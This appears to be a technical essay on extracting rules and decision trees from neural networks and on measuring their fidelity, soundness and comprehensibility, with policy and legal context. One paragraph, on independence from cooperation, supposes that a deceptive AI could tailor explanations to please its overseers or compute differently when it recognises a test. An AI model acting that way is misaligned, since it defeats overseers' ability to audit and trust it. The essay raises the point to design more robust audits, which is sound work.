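Wing points out that a proof about a learned model should cover the kinds of data that the real world produces, rather than all possible inputs, as a traditional proof often does. A recruitment tool should be fair to future applicants who resemble the present ones, but it does not need to be fair on random noise. This makes D, the description of the data, the difficult part. Describing unseen data requires assumptions, perhaps the same ones used to build the model, and if they are wrong, the proof is worth little. Wing suggests checking D separately with statistical tools, or starting with a description simple enough to inspect by hand and refining it.

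The property also depends on the task. In a 2020 draft of the article, Wing gives the example of a network that recognises cars. On the road it should recognise a car despite a dent in the door, but in a factory's quality control it should notice the dent.

Wing's P is close to what Jacovi and colleagues call a contract, and D specifies the context in which the contract applies. To address Pritchard's concern, P should hold with some margin, and D should include cases close to the expected ones. Trustworthiness defined this way can be tested, but only for properties that someone can formalise. Wing accepts this limit and doubts that transparency or ethics can be formalised at all.

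### What the policy lists ask for

*Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which an expert group wrote for the European Commission, contains the best-known official list of requirements. Under the guidelines, AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and it should meet seven requirements, from human oversight to accountability. In 2020 the group added a checklist that developers can use to assess their own systems. The American counterpart is *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk management framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising. It lists seven characteristics to be balanced according to the system's use. NIST treats "valid and reliable" as the base for the others, but sets no thresholds that a system must reach.

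*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives a rather different list of 16 capabilities, including several kinds of reasoning, the ability to revise conclusions when new information arrives, and explanations that trace each answer back to known sources. The table sorts the items from all three lists by how directly one could test them. The sorting involves some judgement, since even testing robustness requires deciding which disturbances matter.

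| List | Fairly direct tests exist | Testable once someone fixes a definition or standard | Mainly procedure or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | technical robustness and safety | privacy and data governance; fairness | human oversight; transparency; societal and environmental well-being; accountability |
| NIST | valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient | explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; fair | accountable and transparent |
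| Lenat and Marcus | deduction; handling of "every" and "some"; handling of "believes", "hopes" and "possibly"; speed | explanation; induction; analogy; inference to the best explanation; theory of mind; revising conclusions; contexts; knowledge of its own knowledge; language and embodiment; breadth of knowledge | arguments for and against; explicit ethics |

Fairness shows why the definition matters. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 60 of 100 in another. A lender that could predict repayment perfectly would approve only the applicants who would repay. It would make no mistakes in either group, so its decisions would be fair if fairness means equal error rates, but unfair if it means equal approval rates. To approve the same share of both groups, the lender would have to refuse some people who would repay or approve some who would not.

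Extraction is relevant to only some of the requirements on these lists. Jacovi and colleagues looked for methods of explanation and analysis suited to each of the European requirements, and found none for a fallback plan or for redress, which means remedying the harm a system has done to people. An extracted rule may show why a lender refused someone, but it doesn't give that person a way to appeal.

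Lenat and Marcus propose using explicit knowledge that people have written and curated, rather than extraction. Their example is Cyc, a project that Lenat led for decades. Cyc draws conclusions from its stored facts and rules of thumb, and can show the source of each step. They want to combine it with language models, but this would leave open what the language models themselves have learned. If a model misinterprets a question before passing it to Cyc, Cyc may reason correctly and still answer the wrong question. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (Tudor, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler, open-source logic reasoner instead and adds two capabilities to the list: detecting inconsistencies and reasoning about alternative possible worlds. This approach also obtains explanations by reasoning from explicit knowledge,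 and uses a language model to translate to and from ordinary language.

### Whether the law requires extraction

Unlike the guidelines and the NIST framework, which are voluntary, the European Union's AI Act is binding. Two of its articles come closest to requiring extraction. Under Article 13, providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions covering matters such as accuracy and known limitations. The article does not prescribe a method, so a provider could try to comply with documentation, test results and a readable display.

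Article 86 concerns people affected by a decision, such as an applicant whose loan a bank refuses on the advice of a high-risk system. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, the applicant can demand clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A bank might satisfy this by explaining that the system produced a score, that an employee reviewed it, and that existing debts weighed most heavily. The bank needs some insight into the network to know that debts weighed most heavily, but a full set of extracted rules goes well beyond what the article's wording requires. The right also has exceptions, for instance for safety components in road traffic and energy supply. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, insists on more: explanations must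 let people challenge decisions effectively. If courts agree, explanations that misdescribe the network will be harder to defend.

Article 13 does not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. It is less clear when Article 86 applies. Before the amendment, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gave a starting date of 2 August 2026. The postponement may not cover Article 86, because it is in the Act's chapter on monitoring and remedies rather than among the duties for high-risk systems. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so whether it covers decisions made before December 2027 is open to dispute.

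Neither article, then, requires anyone to extract a network's knowledge. In a passage reproduced on ethics-guides.netlify.app, the European expert group even concedes that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. In such cases, the group accepts other measures, including traceability and auditability.

### Seven requirements for an extracted description

Someone can use an extracted description to decide whether a system meets its contract only if what they find in the description also holds for the system and they can act on it. Considering how these conditions could fail leads to seven requirements. No single source lists all seven. Fidelity, soundness, causal faithfulness and comprehensibility come from the literature, and the other three extend ideas found there.

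An auditor might read a lender's extracted rules, find nothing objectionable and approve a network that behaves differently. High fidelity, meaning close agreement between the rules and the network on a stated set of inputs, guards against this. *Evaluation Metrics for Symbolic Knowledge Extracted from Machine Learning Black Boxes* (Sabbatini and Calegari, 2022) lists fidelity among the most common measures of extracted knowledge. It suits audits well because an auditor who wants to know how a network treats large groups of people can usually tolerate a small, known rate of disagreement.

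Certification requires more than a high rate of agreement. If a description agrees with an aircraft's collision-avoidance network in 99.9 percent of cases, the remaining 0.1 percent may be the cases in which aircraft collide. A certifier therefore needs the description to be sound, meaning that everything it says is true of the network. But a sound description can still leave out a lot. "The network refuses all applicants without income" may be true and omit fifty other grounds for refusal. The description must therefore also be complete, meaning that everything the network does within the stated scope follows from it. Sabbatini and Calegari use "completeness" for something weaker, the share of inputs to which some rule applies. Rules could cover every input and be wrong about half of them. The stricter meaning comes from logic, and requiring it together with soundness is an inference from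 the needs of certification.

A description that is sound and complete for every relevant input predicts all the outputs. That may be enough for a certifier, but an engineer debugging the network also needs to know how it produces them. If a network that adds handwritten digits gives a wrong sum, it may have misread a digit or stored a wrong answer for that pair, and the two faults need different repairs. The engineer therefore needs a causally faithful description, one that names the internal steps that produce the output, as shown by intervening on them. Such interventions are a standard test in mechanistic interpretability. Michel–Delétie and Sarker warn that explanations added to a finished system may not reflect how it actually works, and intrinsic trust, as Jacovi and colleagues define it, also depends on the model's real reasoning. Causal faithfulness matters for oversight too, because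 a system that behaves well for the wrong reasons may stop behaving well when circumstances change.

An exact description must also be comprehensible, meaning that a person or a checking program can use it within a stated effort. For example, a loan officer can trace a refusal in ten minutes. The literature has long asked for readability, but Sabbatini and Calegari find no agreed way to measure it. Counting rules is easy but can mislead. In an ordered list, the fourth rule applies only if the first three do not, so a reader has to keep all four in mind. According to Michel–Delétie and Sarker, researchers generally judge the interpretability of their own systems. The definition here adds a stated effort and allows for checking programs, which makes the requirement testable. Auditors and people who want to contest a decision need comprehensibility, though whether explanations help their users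 is a separate question.

Known scope follows from Wing's D. The description must come with the set of inputs for which it is claimed to hold. Wing asks this of claims about a model, and extending it to extracted descriptions is an inference, though a natural one. Without a stated scope, someone might apply rules that researchers checked on one hospital's scans to scans from another hospital's machines, and take the old fidelity score as evidence about the new scans. Certification depends on known scope most directly, since a certificate with no stated limits is either too broad or too vague.

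Correctability means that a change to the description can be carried over to the working system. Without it, an engineer who learns from an accurate description that the lender's rules refer to career breaks can delete those rules from the description, but the network will go on refusing the same applicants. D'Avila Garcez's cycle includes a step of this kind, in which an algorithm translates symbols into a network, and Lenat and Marcus want a trustworthy system to revise its earlier beliefs and answers. Treating correctability as a requirement on extraction is again an inference. Correctability is essential for debugging and for anyone who hopes to stay in control by rejecting a system's reasons. An outside auditor can often do without it, because their job is to report the fault.

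Finally, a system may describe its own workings inaccurately. Tudor and colleagues note that when a user asks a language model why it gave an answer, the explanation may correspond to a different solution or may itself be a hallucination. This is a problem for audits even when the system is honest, and a deceptive system could tailor its explanations to what its overseers hope to hear. Independence from cooperation means that the extraction still works if the model's own reports are wrong or misleading, so it can't rely on asking the model, which is the easiest method for a language model. This requirement, too, is an inference, from findings like these and from Amodei's argument that outward behaviour is poor evidence about deceit. Working from the weights or activations avoids reliance on what a model says about itself, but a model that recognises a test may also compute differently during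 it. A loan classifier makes no statements about itself, so it automatically meets at least the part of the requirement that concerns self-reports.

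## How an extracted description is measured against its network

Fidelity is the easiest of the seven requirements to turn into a number. In Zhou's notation, f_N(x), f_R(x) and h(x) are the network's answer, the extracted description's answer and the right answer. Let D be a distribution over inputs, meaning a statement of how probable each input is, and let P_{x∼D} be the probability for an input drawn from D. Then

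fidelity = P_{x∼D}[ f_R(x) = f_N(x) ]

accuracy = P_{x∼D}[ f_R(x) = h(x) ]

Fidelity limits how far the description's accuracy can differ from the network's, because only cases on which they disagree can create a difference. If the network is right in 90 percent of cases and fidelity is 95 percent, the description must be right in 85 to 95 percent. But equal accuracy does not imply high fidelity. If a description and a network are each 90 percent accurate and never make a mistake on the same case, they disagree on a fifth of all cases.

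When the output is a number, such as a house price, the description and the network rarely agree exactly, so researchers usually report the average size of the difference between their outputs.

### A rule that covers half the approvals

Suppose a lender's network approves an application when at least two of three conditions hold: (A) a steady income, (B) a clean repayment record, and (C) some savings. An extraction method returns the rule "approve if A and B", and the lender's auditor assumes that the network rejects all other applications.

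| A | B | C | Network | Extracted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | approve | refuse |
| yes | no | no | refuse | refuse |
| no | yes | no | refuse | refuse |
| no | no | yes | refuse | refuse |
| no | no | no | refuse | refuse |

The rule and the network agree on six of the eight possible inputs, so fidelity is 75 percent if all eight are equally likely. If the two inputs on which they disagree make up only 1 percent of real applications, fidelity is 99 percent. If the lender opens a branch where half the applicants have savings and exactly one of the other two conditions, fidelity drops to 50 percent there, although neither the rule nor the network has changed. A fidelity figure therefore means little unless the distribution of inputs is also given.

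A useless description can also have high fidelity. If the network refuses 98 percent of applicants, the description "refuse everyone" has a fidelity of 98 percent. Reporting agreement separately for approvals and refusals exposes the problem, since this description misses every approval.

Soundness and completeness do not depend on how common each input is. For a set S of inputs, a description R is

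- sound if, for every x in S and every answer y, whenever R implies y for x, f_N(x) = y;
- complete if, for every x in S and every answer y, whenever f_N(x) = y, R implies y for x.

By itself, "approve if A and B" is sound for approvals, because the network approves everyone the rule covers, but incomplete, because the network also approves two kinds of applicant that the rule leaves out. Adding the auditor's assumption about refusals gives an answer for every applicant, but it makes the description unsound, because the description then implies that the network refuses those two kinds of applicant. "Approve if A, B or C" is complete for approvals, but unsound, because it also implies approval for applicants who meet only one condition.

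An applicant with a steady income and a clean record can rely on the sound rule. The rule doesn't cover an applicant with a steady income and savings, who would be wrong to give up on applying.

### What a sample can establish

Eight inputs are few enough to check one by one, but most networks have far too many possible inputs, so testers draw a sample. The earlier calculation for a network's failures also applies to disagreements between the description and the network, so 3,000 independent tests without a disagreement put the rate below about 0.1 percent at 95 percent confidence. If some disagreements do turn up, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, guarantees an estimate of the rate within one percentage point at the same confidence from about 18,400 independent cases, whatever the true fidelity.

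These figures hold only for the distribution that the test cases came from. If nobody in the sample had savings, the lender's rule would pass all 3,000 tests and still fail at the new branch. The test cases must also be new to the extraction method, because a method tends to agree with the network more on cases it has already adjusted its rules to fit.

Even a valid bound limits only the average disagreement, so the remaining disagreements could all concern the same small group of applicants. Where available, a proof that covers every input in a region removes the need for sampling.

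### Fidelity to what would have happened

Some explanations describe the network's behaviour only near a single case. LIME, the tool that d'Avila Garcez and Lamb criticised for low fidelity, generates variations of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to variations closer to the original. Its coefficients are supposed to show how much each feature mattered.

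White and d'Avila Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, tested whether such formulas correctly predict what would change a decision. In their illustration, a bank's model refuses Mr Jones a loan on a salary of $32,000 but would grant it at $35,000. They found flip points like this one by changing one feature in steps, holding the others constant, until the model's classification changed. They then calculated the same flip point from the explanation's formula. They rescaled the features and counted an estimate as faithful if it was off by less than 0.25. In one diabetes case, glucose had to fall by 0.557 and the formula gave 0.512, an error of 0.045.

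They compared LIME's algorithms with their own method, CLEAR, on five public data sets. The models were neural networks, except on the iris data, where they used a support vector machine, another kind of classifier. They explained 100 test cases in each run and repeated each experiment 20 times with new artificial data. CLEAR fits its formula to points between the case and the nearest places where the decision changes, and the formula allows for curves and for features that affect one another. CLEAR can also add the true flip points to the data it fits. The table gives the share of faithful estimates.

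| Data set | LIME | CLEAR | CLEAR with flip points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 26% | 80% | 80% |
| Iris flowers | 30% | 80% | 99.8% |
| Diabetes (Pima) | 20% | 57% | 77% |
| Credit card default | 12% | 39% | 55% |
| Breast cancer | 14% | 54% | 81% |

Ordinary accuracy checks would have missed most of LIME's errors, because a formula can classify an applicant correctly and still give a badly wrong distance to the decision boundary. On the credit data, LIME's formulas classified over 94 percent of the test cases correctly, but only 12 percent of their flip points were close.

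The comparison favours CLEAR because, as White and d'Avila Garcez acknowledge, LIME was not designed to find flip points. They argue that a satisfactory explanation must still answer questions about what would have happened under different conditions. The last column also overstates CLEAR's accuracy, because its results come from testing the formula on points that helped to fit it. The middle column is a fairer comparison, and CLEAR still leads there by about 42 percentage points on average. But even CLEAR misjudged most of the flip points for credit, so a bank that used it to advise rejected applicants would often mislead them.

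A further difficulty with flip points is that both methods assume each direct cause can change independently of the others, as *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) observes. Mr Jones, for example, cannot add five years to his employment without also getting older, so an estimate may be faithful to the model and still describe an applicant who could not exist.

### When a network encodes a statement

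Extraction methods may also return general statements in logic, and then it is less obvious what agreement with a network amounts to. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2022), in *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation*, define it using sets of possible situations. Each situation, which they call an interpretation, settles which elementary statements are true. Their definition has these ingredients:

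- X_inf, the states that the network settles into, which for a network that simply turns inputs into outputs are its input-output pairs;
- an encoding map *i*, which links each state to the set of situations it represents;
- an aggregation function, usually union or intersection, which combines those sets into a single set M_N.

Let L be a set of logical statements and M_L the set of situations in which all of them are true. The network is a *neural model* of L if M_N is not empty and

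M_N ⊆ M_L

The network N is a *semantic encoding* of L if, in addition, every statement that is true throughout M_N follows from L. The usual way to show this is to prove that M_N = M_L.

The lender's network has eight settled states, one for each row of the first table. Each input or output unit stands for one statement, such as "A holds" or "the network approves", and the states are combined by union. "If A and B, then approve" is true in all eight states, so the network is a neural model of that rule. "If A and C, then approve" is also true in all eight but does not follow from the first rule, so the network is not a semantic encoding of the first rule. It is a semantic encoding of "approve exactly when at least two conditions hold". A description is therefore sound if the network is a neural model of it, and both sound and complete if the network is a semantic encoding of it.

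Whether a description matches its network depends on the encoding map. Suppose a unit switches on when at least one of its two inputs is on. If "on" means true, the unit computes "or". If "on" means false, the same unit computes "and", because its output is then true only when both inputs are true. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025) mentions another network that can be read both ways, and compares the problem to an argument by the philosopher John Searle. Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, provided that one could match states of the wall to states of the program however one liked. With the same freedom, a network that has a single settled state encodes any set of statements, because one can declare that the state represents the situations in which those statements are true.

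Odense and d'Avila Garcez avoid this by restricting the map. It may assign one neuron to each elementary statement, or it may use a pattern across several neurons to identify the statement and another neuron to give its truth value. They also suggest that small changes in the network's state should correspond to small changes in meaning, but the definition does not require this. In 2025 they wrote that nobody had yet produced general criteria for when a map is relevant to the data. Researchers who report that a network has learned a rule therefore have to justify their choice of map separately, preferably before they know which rule it will produce.

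The 2025 paper also defines fidelity for partial matches, as a score between 0 and 1 that reaches 1 exactly when the network is a neural model of L. This score differs from the probability of agreement. For example, "approve or do not approve" is true of every lender's network, so it has perfect fidelity, although it cannot be used to predict any decision. For a finite set of inputs, d'Avila Garcez and Odense measure the distance between two situations as the share of elementary statements on which they differ. The distance from a network to L is its distance to the nearest situation in which L is true. If the elementary statements are the eight possible approvals, the distance from the lender's network to "approve if A and B" is zero. Adding "and refuse everyone else" raises the distance to 2/8, or 25 percent, which is 100 percent minus the 75 percent calculated earlier.

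For a network whose outputs are probabilities, one suggested measure is the probability that the extracted description L is true. If three outputs are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, the statement that the first two are true and the third is false scores 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.192.

### Testing the internal steps

To test causal faithfulness, researchers change something inside the network. Suppose, according to an extracted description of the digit-adding network, a certain pattern of activation represents the first digit, and a later step adds that digit to the second. Researchers run the network on images of 3 and 4, then on images of 8 and 1. They record the pattern from the second run, then repeat the first run with the recorded pattern in place of the original. If the description is correct, the network should now answer 12, the sum of 8 and 4.

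This is an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. Repeating it over many pairs of inputs gives a measure similar to fidelity:

causal agreement = P[ f_N(x; v ← v(x′)) = f_R(x; u ← u(x′)) ]

Here *v* is the network part being tested, and *u* is the step in the description that *v* supposedly carries out. The arrow means that the researcher replaces *v*'s value for input x with its value for another input, x′.

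One correct prediction is not enough to confirm a description of a network. Two networks can both make exactly the decisions in the lender's table but compute them differently. The first has a hidden unit for each pair of conditions and approves if any of those units is on. The second has a hidden unit that counts the conditions and approves if the count is at least two. Suppose a researcher studying either network suspects that a hidden unit detects A and B together. For an applicant who meets only A, the researcher copies in the unit's value from an applicant who meets A and B. The refusal becomes an approval in both networks, as predicted. If the researcher instead copies the value from an applicant who meets A and C, only the second network switches to approval, because the count for that applicant is two while the first network's unit for A and B is off.

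In a simpler test, called ablation, researchers set a part of the network to zero or to its average value and check whether the output changes. The part may never be zero in normal use, so the network may fail just because its state is unusual. If the output does not change, another part may have compensated. Researchers therefore need controls, such as making the same change to parts that are irrelevant according to the description.

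d'Avila Garcez and Lamb wrote in 2020 that extracting rules by querying a network is already akin to intervention in the sense of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his theory of causation. This is true for inputs. Changing A while B and C stay fixed shows whether A affects the decision. But no set of queries could distinguish the two networks just described, since their answers are always the same. Interventions on internal parts can do so, although several different accounts of the same network may still pass, as researchers who study circuits have found.

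### Measuring whether people can use it

The usual measures of comprehensibility are counts, such as the number of rules, the number of conditions in each rule, or the depth of a decision tree (the number of questions on its longest path). These counts depend heavily on notation. The lender's full policy is one rule in a notation that allows "at least two of A, B and C", but it takes three ordinary if-then rules or a decision tree with six end points. "At least five of ten conditions" is still one rule in the first notation, but it takes 252 if-then rules.

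In *Symbolic Knowledge-Extraction Evaluation Metrics*, Sabbatini and Calegari also wanted to consider the form of the description and the difficulty of each rule, but left this to later research. Two years later, they still knew of no formal way to compare, for example, an "at least M of N" rule in a decision tree with a fuzzy rule in a decision table.

Researchers can instead give people a description and some new cases, ask what the system will decide, and record how often they are right and how long they take. In 2011, Johan Huysmans and colleagues tested decision tables, trees and rules this way and found that people were most accurate and fastest with tables. Such tests fit the requirement that someone can use the description within a stated effort, but they are expensive, and their results may not carry over from short descriptions to long ones, or from students to loan officers. Researchers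 should mark the answers against the network's decisions, because a participant may apply the extracted rule perfectly and still mispredict the network. White and d'Avila Garcez call explanations "just misinformation" when they are easy to follow but have poor fidelity.

Tests with people remain rare. In *Measuring Trustworthiness in Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (2023), Agiollo and Omicini reported that most measures of explanations were ones a computer could calculate, such as length or coverage, and that measures of the human side were basically missing.

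### Combining the measures

An engineer who has to choose among hundreds of extracted descriptions may want a single score for each. The first proposal of this kind, by Sabbatini and Calegari (2024), in *On the Evaluation of the Symbolic Knowledge Extracted from Black Boxes*, multiplies a measure of error by measures of poor readability and poor coverage. Coverage is again the share of inputs for which the description gives any answer. Their next score, FiRe, leaves coverage out and lets the user decide how much readability matters:

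FiRe = p × ⌈r/ψ⌉ × r^0.05

Here *p* is the error, *r* is the number of rules, and a larger ψ reduces the penalty for extra rules. The brackets mean rounding up, and lower scores are better. With ψ = 1, a single rule with an average error of 40 scores 40, while four rules with an error of 5 score 21.4.

In *Symbolic Knowledge Quality Evaluation with WInd* (2025), the same researchers bring coverage back and give each quality its own weight:

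WInd = e^(−3φp²) × e^(−0.01ρr²) × e^(−8ξc²)

Here *c* is the share of inputs without an answer, and φ, ρ and ξ are the weights. Higher scores are better. Sabbatini and Calegari chose the constants 3, 0.01 and 8 after simulations, to keep the three terms balanced over typical values.

Such choices can change which version of the lender's rule scores better. Suppose the short version, "approve if A and B, otherwise refuse", disagrees with the network in 1 percent of cases. The exact version needs three approval rules. Counting only approval rules, and with ψ and all the weights set to 1, FiRe gives the short version 0.01 and the exact version a perfect 0. WInd, where higher is better, gives them about 0.99 and 0.91, so it ranks the short version first. WInd also gives an exact description with 30 rules about 0.0001, while a single rule that is wrong in a quarter of cases gets 0.82. FiRe has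 the opposite weakness, since any description without errors scores 0 however long it is. Sabbatini and Calegari regard zero error as practically impossible, but small networks such as Craven's do have exact descriptions.

Users can change the weights in both scores, and either score may be convenient for choosing between similar descriptions for a low-risk task. A certifier should be more cautious, because a good score for readability can offset an unacceptable error. Both scores also let the user measure error against either the network's answers or the correct ones. If the user chooses the correct answers, a description can improve its score by differing from the network where the network is wrong.

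Agiollo and Omicini doubt that any single formula could measure trustworthiness in general. They recommend many specialised measures, each for one property, which users can weight and combine for their task. One measure they find missing is the share of a network's knowledge that someone can extract, refine and put back so that the network correctly incorporates the change. This measure would apply directly to correctability. They would also count the computation needed for extraction, since even an excellent description is of limited use if it takes too much to obtain.

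## Rules and decision trees from classifiers

Researchers have used these measures longest on classifiers, which are networks that sort each case into one of a few categories, and on descriptions written as if-then rules or decision trees. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection from/into Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Sabbatini, Agiollo and colleagues, 2022) analyses roughly 90 methods for extracting symbolic knowledge from neural networks and other opaque models. The methods differ mainly in how much of the network they examine, which affects what researchers can prove with them, how much computation they need and which networks they can handle.

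### The 1995 classification

Most reviews still use a scheme from Andrews, Diederich and Tickle's *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995). They introduced the terms "decompositional" (reading the weights), "pedagogical" (only querying the network) and "eclectic" (mixing the two) to describe what they called a method's translucency. Averkin and Yaryshev explain in *Rules Acquisition from Classic, Deep and Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (2020) that the scheme also classifies methods by the quality of their rules and by the rules' expressive power (plain if-then rules, for example, or fuzzy rules whose conditions can hold to a degree). Two further criteria in the 1995 survey are whether a method needs a specially trained network and how much computation it takes.

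The quality of extracted rules depends on their accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility and consistency. Rules are comprehensible if there are few of them and each has few conditions. They are consistent if networks trained separately on the same task yield rules that classify new cases in the same way. Consistency is an odd requirement for rules meant to describe a network, because two training runs can produce networks that behave differently, and faithful rules should then differ as well.

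The labels do not always describe how a method works. Averkin and Yaryshev classify Thrun's technique, which produced the rules for the robot arm, as pedagogical, although it works by passing ranges of values through the network's weights.

### Reading rules from the weights

The obvious way to extract rules from a unit's weights is to find sets of inputs that are enough to activate the unit regardless of its other inputs. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, call this the subset method. In one of their examples, a unit A has positive links of equal weight from B, C and D, and a negative link of the same size from E. The subset method returns four rules, one for each choice of three conditions from B, C, D and not E. A single M-of-N rule, "A if at least 3 of {B, C, D, not E}", expresses all four.

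The number of possible subsets doubles with every extra link, so the method needs shortcuts. In 1988, Saito and Nakano allowed no more than four conditions per rule, and still extracted over 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs. A blind search for M-of-N rules would take no less computation. Alexander and Mozer (1995), in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, calculate that a unit with *k* inputs could compute 2*k* × 3^(*k*−1) such expressions, which is 393,660 for ten inputs and over 46 billion for twenty. A practical method therefore has to use the weights to narrow the search.

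Towell and Shavlik made the task easier by starting from networks that were already partly readable. Their system, KBANN, translates rough hand-written rules into a network in which most units stand for a named condition or conclusion, and training then corrects the weights. They assume that every unit ends up almost fully on or almost fully off, and that training does not change what a unit stands for. Their extraction algorithm, MofN, has six steps:

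1. Group each unit's incoming links by similar weight.
2. Give every link in a group the group's average weight.
3. Remove groups that cannot affect whether the unit switches on, or that never do so on the training examples.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the biases, because the earlier steps may have changed when units switch on.
5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of true conditions with a threshold.
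6. Where possible, rewrite the rule without weights.

In their illustration, a unit has seven incoming links. The first two steps give four of them a weight of 1.1 and the other three a weight of 6.1. Suppose the unit activates only when the weights of its active links add up to more than 11. One strong link and all four weak links reach only 10.5, while two strong links reach 12.2 on their own. The weak links therefore never affect the result, and the unit's rule is "at least 2 of the 3 strong inputs".

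The last step can also split one rule into several. Suppose a unit needs a total weight of more than 10 and has four links of weight 5.1 and three of weight 3.5. The weighted rule then becomes three rules without weights, which require two links from the first group, one from the first and two from the second, or all three from the second. If removing the weights would take more than five rules, MofN keeps the weighted rule.

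Towell and Shavlik tested the algorithm on two problems in molecular biology. The first was to recognise promoters, the sites on DNA where a protein binds to start gene expression. They had 106 sequences, half of them promoters, and a set of textbook rules that recognised none of the promoters. The second was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the DNA a cell keeps and the DNA it discards when it makes a protein.

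| | Subset method | MofN |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, promoters | 87% | 99% |
| Fidelity, splice junctions | 86% | 93% |
| Agreement where the network is wrong, promoters | 24% | 10% |
| Agreement where the network is wrong, splice junctions | 38% | 31% |

The subset method needed 322 rules for promoters and 364 for splice junctions. MofN extracted nine rules from a promoter network with about 3,000 links. Towell and Shavlik admit that these nine are "somewhat murky", since several still contain weights, but the rules showed that the network had learned to ignore the textbook conditions about the twist of the DNA helix. This agreed with other evidence that those conditions mattered less than biologists had supposed.

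The fidelity figures come from examples that the networks had trained on, and the lower half of the table shows that the MofN rules usually did not repeat the networks' mistakes. An auditor trying to find out when the promoter network fails would therefore learn very little from its rules, despite their 99 percent fidelity. Towell and Shavlik suggest that this is because extraction removes many weak links whose combined effect reflects accidents of the training data. On new splice junctions the rules were more accurate than the networks, so MofN seems better suited to what Zhou called rule extraction *using* neural networks than to describing the networks.

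It also depends on the names that KBANN supplies. In an ordinary network, hidden units have no names, so MofN would return rules about "unit 17". Even in a knowledge-based network, a unit's meaning can change during training, leaving the rule with a misleading label.

### Growing a tree by asking questions

Trepan avoids both problems by ignoring the hidden units. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) treats extraction as a new learning task in which a tree learns to predict the network's outputs. An ordinary tree learner divides a fixed set of examples again at every branch, so it chooses the lowest tests in the tree from very few examples. Trepan can generate any number of new inputs and use the network to label them.

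It begins by replacing the right answers in the training data with the network's answers. It then expands the tree one node at a time, always choosing the node *n* with the highest value of

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on those inputs. A node that 40 percent of inputs reach, with 90 percent fidelity, scores 0.04. A node that only 10 percent reach, with 50 percent fidelity, scores 0.05, so Trepan expands it first.

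To choose a question, Trepan uses at least 1,000 cases that satisfy all the conditions on the path to the node. If the training data contain too few, it generates more by drawing a value for each feature from that feature's distribution in the training data. It finds the single condition that best separates the network's outputs, then tries to improve the question by adding conditions, which can produce an M-of-N question. A branch ends when, with 95 percent confidence, at least 95 percent of the cases there get the same output. The experiments limited each tree to 15 questions.

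Craven and Shavlik compared Trepan with C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from data. The networks had either no hidden layer or one with up to 40 units, and all percentages are for cases outside the training data.

| Data set | Network accuracy | Trepan accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan fidelity | Questions, Trepan | Questions, C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
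| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

Trepan's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four problems, though the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. This is a good reason for someone who wants a readable classifier to train a network first and extract a tree from it. Counting questions slightly exaggerates how much smaller Trepan's trees are, because one M-of-N question can contain many conditions. But Trepan's tree for the protein-coding data also had far fewer conditions, 36 compared with 155 for C4.5's.

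The trees are less convincing as descriptions of the networks. The promoter tree disagrees with its network in one case out of seven, and its predictions are correct more often than they match the network's. A larger tree might match the network more closely, but it would be harder to read. Trepan can also generate unrealistic inputs, because it draws each feature separately. For a lender's model, it might query the network about a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment, and use part of a small tree to describe applicants who cannot exist.

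Trepan works on any classifier it can query, whatever the classifier's architecture or training. Researchers have since used the same idea to extract trees from networks that play games and control robots.

### A sound search and its cost

Neither MofN nor Trepan guarantees that its rules are true of the network. d'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001), in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, introduced a method that does. It combines queries with a division of the network into parts, and it relies on an ordering of the inputs. In the lender's network that approves anyone who meets two of three conditions, meeting an extra condition never hurts an applicant. If the network approves someone who meets only A and B, it will also approve someone who meets all three, and if it refuses someone who meets only A, it will also refuse someone who meets none. The search therefore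 needs to test only the cases on either side of the boundary between approval and refusal.

This works if each input always pushes the output in the same direction. If an input always pushes the output down, one can negate the input, as with "not E" above. D'Avila Garcez and colleagues call networks with roughly this property regular, and prove that their method is sound and complete for regular networks.

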